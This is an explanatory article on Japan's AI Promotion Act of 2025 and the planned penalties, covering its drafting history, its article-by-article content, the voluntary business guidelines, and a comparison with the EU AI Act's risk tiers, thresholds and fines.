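# Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 and the plan to add penalties to it

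## Voluntary guidelines and the decision to legislate, 2023 to February 2025

Japan's AI Promotion Act is the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. Officially it is Act No. 53 of 2025, and its full title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September 2025. As of December 2026, the Act contains no penalties, but in November 2026 a government panel outlined an amendment that would add binding duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI.

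The Act is a framework law, a statute that sets aims, responsibilities and institutions and leaves the detail to plans, guidelines and other laws. Japan has other such statutes, usually called "basic laws", for fields such as education and disaster response. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who sat on the study group that did the preparatory work for the bill, wrote in *Reading the New AI Law* (2025) that the bill had the character of a basic law. One Asia Lawyers Group, in *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026), finds that only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, in substance addresses companies.

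Most of the argument about the Act has been over how far Japan should rely on soft law (guidance that the state cannot compel anyone to follow) rather than hard law (duties that it can enforce). Before 2025 the national government's AI-specific rules were essentially soft law, though more general laws still applied to AI.

### What existing statutes already covered

Japan's criminal, privacy, copyright and sector laws mostly apply regardless of the tool a person uses. In their *Interim Report* (2025), the AI Strategy Council and the AI Institutional Study Group, two government advisory bodies, cited three actual cases. Someone put celebrities' faces on the performers in sexual videos and posted the results online, which fell under criminal defamation and the Copyright Act. Someone else used generative AI to write a computer virus, which is a crime under the Penal Code. A swindler used AI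 to invent a female character and took money from victims, which is ordinary fraud.

The two bodies also matched fourteen AI risks with the main relevant statutes. Training a model on personal data without consent raises questions under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. The Road Transport Vehicle Act and the Product Liability Act are relevant if a self-driving car malfunctions, as are labour law and anti-discrimination statutes if a hiring tool is biased. Some of the matches are weak. The only entry for a person who becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and dies by suicide is the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures, and the entry is "none" for the loss of human control over artificial general intelligence.

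Regulators had meanwhile been explaining how the old statutes applied to AI. The Personal Information Protection Commission issued a warning on generative AI in June 2023, and in March 2024 a subcommittee of the Agency for Cultural Affairs published its view of how copyright law applies to AI training. Japan still lacked a single account of good practice for any business that builds or uses AI, and two ministries set out to write one.

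### The AI Guidelines for Business

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, together with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The ministries merged MIC's guidelines on AI research (2017) and AI use (2019) with METI's guidelines on governance (2022), according to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). Each ministry convened its own panel of experts. A month-long public consultation drew 3,947 comments, according to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024).

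In the preface to the current edition, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the ministries explain that they chose soft law because lawmaking lags behind the technology, detailed rules might inhibit innovation, and an ageing country with a shrinking workforce has reason to want AI in use. They therefore set goals and let each business decide how to meet them, with effort in proportion to the risk. The only sanction they mention is that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate.

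The Guidelines address developers, who build and train AI models and systems; providers, who put AI systems into products or services and supply them to others; and business users, who use AI systems in their own work. One company can hold several of these roles. The Guidelines are not directed at private individuals who use AI outside business, though the ministries ask companies to protect them.

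Ten principles apply across the roles. Seven of them (human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability) are tasks for each business, while the other three (education, fair competition and innovation) are to be pursued with the rest of society. The principles are very general, and the ministries get specific only when they describe what each role should do.

Under the fairness principle in MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), businesses should try to eliminate harmful bias and consider involving a human instead of letting AI decide alone. If an employer wants to use an AI tool to rank job applicants, the developer of the model should train it on representative data and check it for bias. The provider that sells the tool should regularly evaluate its inputs, its outputs and the grounds for its decisions. The employer,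 as business user, should watch for bias in what it feeds into the tool and tell the people concerned that the output is used in a business decision. Because the output affects how a particular person is evaluated, a human should make the judgement. The employer should also work with the provider to set up a help desk that answers questions and takes requests. An employer that does none of this faces no penalty under the Guidelines, so a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to rely on the labour and discrimination statutes.

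The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, to work out international rules for generative AI. By December 2023 they had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) shows that MIC and METI carried over twelve items from the Process into the first edition of the Guidelines, to cover the most advanced systems. Among other things, businesses should evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, publish a system's capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect their systems against both insiders and outsiders, and label AI-generated content where technically feasible. Since February 2025 developers have also been able to report publicly, again voluntarily, on how well they follow the code. MIC and METI note that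 25 organisations had done so by March 2026, nine of them Japanese companies.

### A "living document" and its revisions

The ministries call the Guidelines a living document and revise them each year, finishing in March, the last month of Japan's fiscal year. Officials gather comments from panel members, survey businesses and review developments abroad, then use the results to list points to change. METI's expert group works on the text alongside MIC's AI Governance Study Group. On the MIC side, a parent body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, gives approval, according to the secretariat's *Activities in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

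Version 1.01, of 22 November 2024, was a routine update. Version 1.1, of 28 March 2025, made larger changes, which the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) describes. The ministries sorted AI risks into technical ones, such as attacks on a system or false output, and social ones, such as disinformation or leaks of trade secrets. They also defined unfair bias as bias that unreasonably disadvantages particular people without a reasonable justification, and added material on models that handle several kinds of media.

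The current edition, version 1.2 of 31 March 2026, mainly adds material on AI agents. In *Fiscal Year 2025 Updates to the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), MIC and METI define an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to reach a particular goal. They also added definitions and risks for "physical AI" such as robots. Under the guidelines, businesses should now build in points where a human decides, give agents only the permissions they need, and check the record of what agents have done. The ministries also clarified a point that had confused readers, that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and then supplies the resulting system is both a developer and a provider.

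These additions left the list of risks untidy. MIC conceded in its own papers that the material on agents had been added to the older text unsystematically, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Working Group on AI Risks Moves to Draft Classification* (2026). In August 2026 the two ministries' panels therefore set up a nine-member working group under Hiroshi Nakagawa, an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo, to review the ten pages of the appendix that describe AI risks. The group met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October, and moved from a draft list of risks to a draft method for classifying them. A new edition is due in late March 2027. Little is publicly known about the substance of the work, because the secretariat did not publish its explanatory papers from any of the three meetings and the minutes do not record what any member said. The group's terms of reference make publication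 the rule and secrecy the exception, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun objected that the reverse was happening in practice. The complaint has some force for companies that use the Guidelines as a checklist, because they will have to reorganise their own checks to match a classification they have not yet seen.

### The 2024 draft for frontier models

The government worked on a possible statute alongside the Guidelines from the beginning. It set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, on 11 May 2023. Two weeks later the Council published a first survey of the issues, which led to the Guidelines. The Council is separate from the AI Strategy Headquarters, the body of ministers that the Act later created.

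Politicians in the governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted to go further. Reuters reported, in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, that the party's AI project team planned to draft rules, with criminal penalties, for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Four lawyers, including Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, were working with the team. In February 2024 they published a private proposal, which neither the party nor the government had adopted.

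*Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024) began with two cases in which the Japanese government would lack information about a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima Process offers such a model in Japan. The government would know nothing about the model's training data or security, so it could not assess the risk. In the second, something goes wrong with an American or European model. The developer would answer first to the regulators with legal powers over it, and the Japanese government would learn less, and later.

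Their remedy was to let the state designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale or with certain purposes. A designated developer would have had seven duties:

- to test the safety of AI in high-risk areas, internally and with outsiders
- to share information about risks with other companies and the government
- to invest in cybersecurity that protects unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
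- to have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them
- to let users know when they are dealing with generative AI
- to publish what its AI can and cannot do
- to promote research on the social risks of AI

The seven correspond to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the US government in 2023. Companies or industry bodies would have written the detailed standards. *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, 2024) describes this arrangement as co-regulation, in which the government defines what to do and the private sector determines how. Developers would have reported regularly to the state or to a third party such as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates the safety of AI models. The state could have published its assessment, demanded corrections and, after an incident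 or a breach, inspected premises. Tonomura and colleagues proposed administrative fines and criminal penalties for breaches of the reporting duty or of an order. They left open the amounts and the harder question of how to measure "scale".

### Why the study group preferred existing laws

The Liberal Democratic Party's own position was milder. Its *AI White Paper 2024*, published on 11 April, favoured soft law with only the minimum necessary hard law. A Cabinet Office paper of May 2024 still had a separate section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, and stated that guardrails and innovation do not conflict. On 2 August 2024 the AI Institutional Study Group began work under the AI Strategy Council. It heard fifteen witnesses, including Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm, Meta, the Japanese developer Preferred Networks and the city of Kobe. The two bodies adopted their interim report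 on 4 February 2025. Tonomura and Ikegai sat on the study group and Okada on the Council, so three of the five people behind the 2024 draft took part in a process that reached quite different conclusions.

The Council and the study group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but they saw two drawbacks. First, a penal rule must define clearly what it forbids, which takes time and makes the rule inflexible. Second, it may hinder the development of the field it governs. They thought the second drawback especially great in Japan, where companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule could make them hold back research and services it does not prohibit. Guidelines can change as fast as the technology, though they depend on goodwill. The two bodies therefore concluded that the state should respect voluntary effort and use legal regulation only where it cannot expect such effort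 to work. Where a statute already covered a field, the responsible ministry should try that statute first.

They also had doubts about thresholds based on size. Other countries had set them by the computation used to train a model or by its number of users, but capable models were appearing that did not depend on size. The same doubts apply to the 2024 draft, which would have selected developers partly by scale.

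Fukuoka adds a more legal reason. AI has so many uses that one statute with one set of penalties would fit few of them well, and laws on medical devices or road vehicles can balance the interests in their own fields more precisely. Fukuoka concludes that a lack of penalties does not show that the law would be ineffective, though some sector laws have yet to catch up with AI. This argument is persuasive for a diagnostic tool or a car, but much less so for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no sector until someone builds it into a product. The 2024 draft dealt only with such models.

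The two bodies did want legislation to give the government a legal basis for a central body to direct AI policy, for a national strategy, and for asking companies at home and abroad to cooperate when it gathers information or investigates a serious incident. They expected even a statute without penalties to have some effect, since companies feel bound by a duty once it is written into law. The interim report therefore reflected the concern about information behind the 2024 draft, but did not include the means of compelling companies to answer.

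In *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, Selen Dogan Kosterit (2025) writes that the government signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024, then changed its view because major countries came to see strict rules as a barrier to innovation. This probably explains part of the change, but the dates do not fit neatly. President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, but the study group had already published its draft report on 26 December 2024, and the ruling party had come out for mostly soft law months before that. Fukuoka regards the bill as a small correction to a soft-law policy that Japan had held all along.

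### The bill and the case for it

The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025 and sent it to the Diet. In its *Outline of the AI Bill*, the Cabinet Office gave two reasons why Japan needed a new law on top of its existing ones.

One reason was that Japan lagged in AI. Private investment in AI there was about $0.7 billion in 2023, the twelfth highest in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States, $7.8 billion in China and $3.8 billion in Britain. Japanese people and companies also used generative AI far less than those elsewhere. The other reason was public anxiety, for which the Cabinet Office cited a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG.

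| Share of respondents | Japan | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 35% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | 47% | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 39% | 30% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 65% | 67% | 56% |

The 13% is stronger evidence of anxiety than the 77%. It was the lowest figure among the 17 countries in the KPMG survey, so Japanese distrust of the existing rules stands out. The Council and the study group had reported that the 77% was in the middle of the full range, although it looks high beside the three countries the Cabinet Office chose for comparison. They also cited a survey in which 66% of respondents wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the criminal use and abuse of AI, the most common request.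 The bill submitted to the Diet had no penalties and left crime and abuse to existing statutes.

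## What the Act passed in May 2025 requires and permits

The bill spent three months in the Diet. The minister responsible answered questions on it before the full lower house on 8 April 2025, the cabinet committee of each house attached a resolution, and the bill passed on 28 May. The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The rest, including the provisions on the AI Strategy Headquarters, took effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act. Cabinet Office officials explained in a January 2025 memo to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, that they wanted the extra time to prepare the headquarters and the AI Basic Plan. The memo also gives the drafters' reasons for each article, which makes the Act's often vague wording much easier to interpret.

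The committees' resolutions set out how the Diet wants the government to act, without changing the text of the Act. The lower house committee's resolution has fifteen points, including requests for research on AI alignment (getting AI to act in line with human ethics, values and goals), strict use of existing laws against deepfake pornography, and support for Japanese-language models. The upper house committee's resolution of 27 May has twenty points. It repeats most of the lower house committee's points and adds concerns such as jobs lost to AI and waste heat from data centres.

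### Purpose, definition and principles

Under Article 1, the Act aims to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy by promoting AI research and use. Japan already had a basic law on science and innovation and another on the digital society, but neither dealt with national security. The drafters argued in the Cabinet Office memo that the science law covered only research and the digital law only the use of information, while AI moves from laboratory to market so fast that one policy has to cover both research and use. They modeled the Act on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which also runs from research to practical use.

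Article 2 defines AI-related technology very broadly. In the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), the definition covers technology that artificially substitutes for the human intellectual abilities of cognition, inference and judgement. It also covers the technology of information systems that use such functions to turn an input into an output. The drafters gave machine learning and language processing as examples of the first category. In the second, they included chips that speed up training, methods for cleaning data, and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. They did not tie the definition to any task because they mainly had general-purpose AI in mind.

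The definition does not depend on a model's size, risk or purpose, so the law applies to both a frontier model and a machine-learning tool that sorts invoices. This breadth does little harm while the duties are light, but a law with fines would need a narrower definition, or at least narrower duties.

Article 3 sets out four principles specific to AI. Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive, since the technology matters to the economy and national security. Policy should cover every stage from basic research to daily use. Research and use should be transparent, because misuse can lead to crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. Finally, Japan should work with other countries and try to lead that cooperation.

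The transparency principle is the closest the Act comes to a general safety rule. Under Article 3(4), transparency and other necessary measures "must be implemented", but the paragraph does not specify who must implement them. The drafters justified the principle partly by arguing that Japan must relieve public anxiety if it wants more people to use AI. They cited a 2024 poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than anxious about it, while about 70% of those who had not were more anxious than hopeful. The poll is weak support for that argument, since people who are hopeful about AI are also more likely to try it.

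### Who has to do what

Articles 4 to 8 give each part of society a duty, in wording of different strengths.

| Article | Who | Duty | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | National government | Make and carry out AI policy; use AI in its own work | "is responsible for" the policy; "is to promote" its own use |
| 5 | Local governments | Make and carry out policies that suit their area | "is responsible for" |
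| 6 | Universities and other research bodies | Do research, spread the results, train specialists, cooperate with public policy | "endeavor" |
| 7 | Businesses | Use AI actively to work better and create new industries | "endeavor" |
| 7 | Businesses | Cooperate with national and local policy | "must" |
| 8 | Citizens | Learn about AI and cooperate with public policy | "endeavor" |

Article 9 then tells the national government to strengthen the links between itself, local governments, research bodies and businesses.

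The Japanese text distinguishes "endeavor" from "must" just as clearly. It uses *tsutomeru* (to make an effort) for research bodies and citizens and *shinakereba naranai* (must do) for the cooperation of businesses. The drafters chose the stronger wording because businesses connect research to the rest of society and so have an especially important part in putting AI to use. A university that has made some effort has complied with Article 6, so a breach would be hard to show, but a company that flatly refuses to cooperate has broken Article 7. The state can point this out, even publicly, but the Act gives it no power to fine the company or order it to comply.

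Companies must cooperate with whatever measures the national and local governments carry out, so this duty requires nothing of a company until an official asks for something. The Act also does not specify how much cooperation is enough, so a company that answers three questions out of ten could argue that it has cooperated.

Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, uses AI in business, or intends to do any of these. One Asia Lawyers Group points out that this includes a company whose staff merely use generative AI at work. A company that does none of these things and doesn't intend to falls outside the article, so the duty to use AI actively applies only to those who have already decided to use it.

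The Act does not mention companies abroad. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, the minister told the lower house on 8 April 2025 that the Act covers foreign businesses that serve people or companies in Japan, for example by developing or offering AI in Japanese. The AI Strategy Headquarters later took the same view in a footnote to its guideline under Article 13. Because the Act has no penalties, the question is unlikely to reach a court. In practice, the Act's reach abroad depends on whether foreign companies choose to answer Japanese officials.

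### How an Article 16 investigation works

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to supervision. It tasks the state with studying AI and acting on the results but gives it hardly any powers to do so.

The state first collects information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad. It needs no incident or suspicion to do this, and the drafters expected it to send questionnaires to companies and public bodies. The state also analyses cases in which someone has infringed citizens' rights or interests by developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose or by an inappropriate method. The Act does not define those phrases. The drafters gave four examples when they explained the same words in Article 3:

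- A developer trains a model on virus-writing so that people with no expertise can produce malware.
- A developer knowingly trains a model on a pirate site and does nothing to stop it from producing near-copies.
- A swindler uses AI to imitate another person's voice.
- An employee types customers' data or company secrets into an AI tool without knowing who will receive them.

Read literally, Article 16 provides for the analysis of cases only after someone has suffered harm. However, it also allows "other research and studies" that help to promote AI, which seems broad enough to include near misses. The upper house committee asked the government to detect both accidents and signs of possible accidents early.

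Suppose a company abroad runs an app that turns ordinary photographs into nude ones, and pupils in Japan use it on their classmates. The police can pursue the users as far as existing criminal law allows. Officials acting under Article 16 can study the app and ask the company how it filters requests and what it has done about complaints, but they cannot use the article to demand documents, question staff or enter premises. Their request has legal weight only because Article 7 requires the company to cooperate. A university in the same position would only have to make an effort to cooperate.

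Once officials have the results, they give guidance, advice or information to research bodies, businesses or others, or take "other necessary measures". The drafters had in mind warnings to the public, changes to the government's own AI policy, and a review of existing rules. One Asia Lawyers Group stress that the Act says the state "is to" act on the results, rather than that it "may". According to press reports they cite, officials have also considered publicly naming companies in some cases. The Act has no clause on naming, so the government would presumably treat it as a way of providing information or as another necessary measure.

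If the app company refuses to answer, it breaches Article 7 but faces no consequences under the Act. If it answers but ignores the advice, it is less clear that it has breached the Act, because cooperating with a policy may not require following every recommendation. To compel the company, officials have to find another law it has broken. This was still the case in early December 2026, although the government plans to change it, as Nippon.com reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

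### The headquarters, the plan and the review clause

Articles 19 to 28 set up the AI Strategy Headquarters within the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, promotes the plan's implementation, and coordinates other important AI policy across government.

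Its powers are mainly over other public bodies. Under Article 25, it may request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It may ask anyone else for cooperation only when it finds this "particularly necessary". The drafters expected to use this second power to hear outside experts and did not present the power as a way to investigate companies.

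Japan already had ministerial councils for science and for digital policy, but each could deal with only part of AI policy, so the drafters wanted a separate body. They gave its staff work to the Cabinet Office, which handles long-term and specialised subjects, and placed it in the bureau that already ran science policy. Both Diet committees worried that the ministries would protect their own jurisdictions. They asked the government to prevent this, to recruit AI specialists from the private sector, and to set up a diverse expert panel soon that included people who know the ethical, legal and social problems of AI.

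Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chaired the panel's third meeting on 5 December 2025. The minutes list eleven members as present. Five came from companies, including Sony, NEC and the AI developer Sakana AI. Three were legal specialists who had taken part in the earlier argument over penalties. Fukuoka had defended a law without them, while Ikegai and Okada had helped write the 2024 draft that included them. The head of AISI also attended. The panel therefore had the legal knowledge the committees wanted, but nobody present came from a consumer or human rights group.

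Article 18 is the legal basis of the AI Basic Plan. The plan must set out the government's basic policy on AI, the measures it will take, and anything else needed to carry them out. The headquarters writes a draft, the prime minister puts it to the cabinet, and the government publishes the plan without delay. Changes to the plan follow the same process. The Act sets no deadline for the first plan and no interval for revising it.

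The review clause, Article 2 of the supplementary provisions, changed between the draft and the final text. In January 2025 the drafters intended the government to reconsider the law if new AI risks appeared or seemed likely to appear. The Act as passed drops that condition. It requires the government to review how the Act is working, in view of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to take whatever measures it finds necessary. The government can therefore propose tougher rules without first showing that a new risk exists. The clause sets no deadline.

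### The Article 13 guideline

Article 13 requires the national government to establish guidelines in line with the intent of international norms. The drafters had the Hiroshima AI Process especially in mind. They reasoned that because these norms do not require countries to coerce anyone, guidelines without legal force would be enough.

The government wrote it quickly. It consulted the public on an outline from 21 to 27 November 2025, and the Cabinet Office took public comments on the full draft from 5 to 11 December. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, supported the voluntary approach but objected to the timetable. It argued that the government has to work with industry if it wants companies to act voluntarily, and that it cannot learn what industry thinks in about a week. The federation asked for about a month.

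The ministers adopted the text on 19 December as the AI Strategy Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). They listed ten elements for everyone to consider, and asked people and organisations to respond in proportion to their size, their position and the risks involved. They declined to define "appropriate" AI because the risks and the public's tolerance of them may change.

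For businesses, and for research bodies that supply their AI to others, there are five more specific requests:

- to manage risks over the whole life of an AI system, with senior managers involved
- to explain, within reason, where training data and outputs come from, and to tell users about a system's limits
- to guard against criminal misuse and harmful output, and to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content
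- to prepare a business continuity plan in case a system fails
- to keep talking to the holders of data and intellectual property about how AI uses their material

The guideline's passages on data are its most detailed. If a publisher suspects that a company has trained a model on the publisher's novels and requests disclosure, the company should respond as far as it can. Even if it cannot trace the link between an output and the training data, or regards the data as a trade secret, it should consider the request sincerely and discuss it. The headquarters also wants companies whose AI has a large social impact to try to find ways of returning some of the benefit to rights holders. The guideline does not require any of these steps, so if the company took none of them, the publisher would have to rely on copyright law.

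The guideline also applies to public bodies and citizens. Under the guideline, each ministry should appoint an officer for AI governance, and the government should clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. Citizens should check the sources of information they get from AI and avoid using it for slander or disinformation.

This left Japan with two sets of voluntary guidance. The Article 13 guideline has a basis in statute, comes from the whole cabinet and addresses everyone, while the older AI Guidelines for Business come from two ministries and deal only with business. In January 2025 the drafters cited the AI Guidelines for Business as an existing guideline of the kind Article 13 calls for, and said the term could also include new ones. Once the new guideline existed, the headquarters placed it above the others. It told businesses to make use of the other domestic guidelines, and committed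 the government to revising them to fit the intent of the new one.

Neither document binds companies. The headquarters wrote that they wanted to encourage voluntary efforts, and One Asia Lawyers Group also regard the Article 13 guideline as not legally binding. The argument that the guideline is a government measure, and that Article 7 therefore obliges companies to cooperate with it, is weak for these reasons.

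The ten elements in the Article 13 guideline match the ten principles in the AI Guidelines for Business one for one, except that "AI literacy" replaces education. One Asia Lawyers Group advises companies to use the Act and the Article 13 guideline for general direction, and the longer AI Guidelines for Business to work out internal procedures. A company that already follows the AI Guidelines for Business probably has little to add, though it should check the requests on continuity planning and rights holders.

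### The argument over penalties

The government thought the Act did not need penalties because other laws already had them. Its one-page summary presents the Act as an addition to the Penal Code and industry-specific laws. For conduct that is harmful but not clearly illegal, the government relied on official advice, the possibility of bad publicity, and the tendency of Japanese companies to follow statutory duties. The AI Strategy Council and its study group had emphasised that tendency.

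Much of this works through ordinary administrative channels. On 3 March 2026, for instance, the health ministry sent the Article 13 guideline to the Japan Hospital Association and asked it to inform its members. A hospital that hears about the guideline from both its regulator and its association has good reason to read it, whether or not it is binding.

Both Diet committees passed the bill with reservations. The lower house committee asked the government to study effective measures against businesses that ignore guidance or advice on matters that could pose serious risks. The upper house committee made a similar request but did not limit it to serious risks, and it included overseas businesses. Both also wanted the government to consider regulation, with stricter rules for greater risks, if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

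The concern about overseas businesses is the most serious problem for the government's position. Both committees noted that most of the generative AI services used in Japan are foreign, but the study group's argument about compliance concerned companies in Japan. Publicity may well work on a large foreign developer with many Japanese customers, but the maker of the nude-photo app has no reputation in Japan to protect. Some foreign organisations already report voluntarily under the Hiroshima AI Process, though those that volunteer are the least likely to need a penalty.

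Article 16 also only partly addresses the concern about late information that motivated the 2024 draft by Tonomura and colleagues. It gives Japanese officials a legal basis for asking questions, which they had lacked, but a foreign developer can still respond first to regulators with stronger powers.

Fukuoka replied to these objections that laws for particular industries can set penalties more precisely than a general AI law. The committees themselves also saw drawbacks in strong powers of investigation, so they asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid demanding too much disclosure. In the lower house resolution, this request appears in the same paragraph as the call for effective measures.

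One Asia Lawyers Group, writing in August 2026, argues that the Act carries risks for companies even though it has no penalties. The government might name them, the review clause lets it propose a stricter law, and the Diet has already told it to consider one. The group sees the Act as a first step toward tighter regulation. That prospect gives a company that expects to do business in Japan for years a good reason to cooperate, because widespread refusals would strengthen the case for penalties. An operator that can close one website and open another has much less reason to cooperate.

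## How the Act differs from the EU AI Act

As of December 2026, the Act sets no penalty for the maker of the nude-photo app if it ignores Japanese officials. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has banned the sale of such apps since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act mainly binds "providers", who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and "deployers", who use an AI system in their work. A provider under the EU Act may therefore be either a developer or a provider under Japan's AI Guidelines for Business.

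| | AI Promotion Act (December 2026) | EU AI Act (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Better lives and economic growth through AI research and use | Protection of health, safety and fundamental rights; a single market; uptake of trustworthy AI |
| Definition of AI | Technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and systems that use it | Machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions |
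| Who is bound | Government, research bodies, businesses, citizens | Providers, deployers, importers, distributors |
| Banned uses | None | Nine practices |
| High-risk systems | No such category | Listed sensitive uses and safety-related parts of certain products |
| General-purpose models | No separate rules | Duties for all providers, and more for models with systemic risk |
| Duties before release | None | Documentation for models now; risk controls for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
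| Incident reporting | No duty to report; the state can study cases and ask questions | Serious incidents, for systemic-risk models now and for high-risk systems once their rules apply |
| Supervising bodies | No regulator; the AI Strategy Headquarters coordinates policy | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| Maximum fines | None | 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |

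### Risk tiers and changed dates

The European Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal, but before selling them, providers will have to assess and reduce risks, use good enough data to limit discrimination, write technical documentation, and make logging and human oversight possible. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products such as lifts (Annex I of the EU AI Act), and others because they have a sensitive use such as hiring, exam scoring or credit (Annex III).

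The third level's duties concern openness. A chatbot's users should know they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label. All other systems, such as spam filters, have no duties specific to their risk. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its answers to common questions.

The EU changed several dates in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

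| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Fines on providers of these models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
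| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | Not in the original law | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The 10^25 threshold

The EU regulates general-purpose models separately because the same model can be used in a spam filter or a hiring tool. It places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm.

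Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception.

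The European rule partly addresses the Japanese study group's objection to thresholds based on size. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

### A worked example

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of 2 billion euros offers a general-purpose model in both Japan and the EU. The company used 2×10^25 operations to train the model, and a customer uses it to screen job applicants.

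Under the AI Promotion Act, the company and the customer must both cooperate with public policy, for instance if officials ask about complaints of bias. Neither has to file anything before release, and the amount of computation makes no difference. Under the voluntary guidelines, the customer should also tell applicants about the tool and leave the judgement to a human. As of December 2026, the Act has no fines for either of them.

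In the EU, the company is at twice the threshold and has to notify the Commission. Like every provider of a general-purpose model, it must also meet the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities
- to explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law
- to publish a summary of the training content

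The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four additional duties for a company whose model poses systemic risk. The company must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

If the customer buys a finished screening tool, it is a deployer. If it builds its own tool on the model, or uses a general chatbot for screening, it can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the heavier duties. The company must then agree in writing with the customer on the information and technical access the customer needs. A company that sold a complete AI system must also hand over documentation and disclose known failures, unless it clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many sellers will probably add that restriction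 to their terms.

In its worked examples, the European Commission's *Employment* page classes a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even when recruiters can override it, because the ranking still shapes the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews, or sorts CVs into a searchable database, is exempt.

From 2 December 2027, a deployer of such a tool will have to put competent people in charge of overseeing it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

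Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines on model providers at 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The percentage sets the cap for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum fine is 60 million euros.

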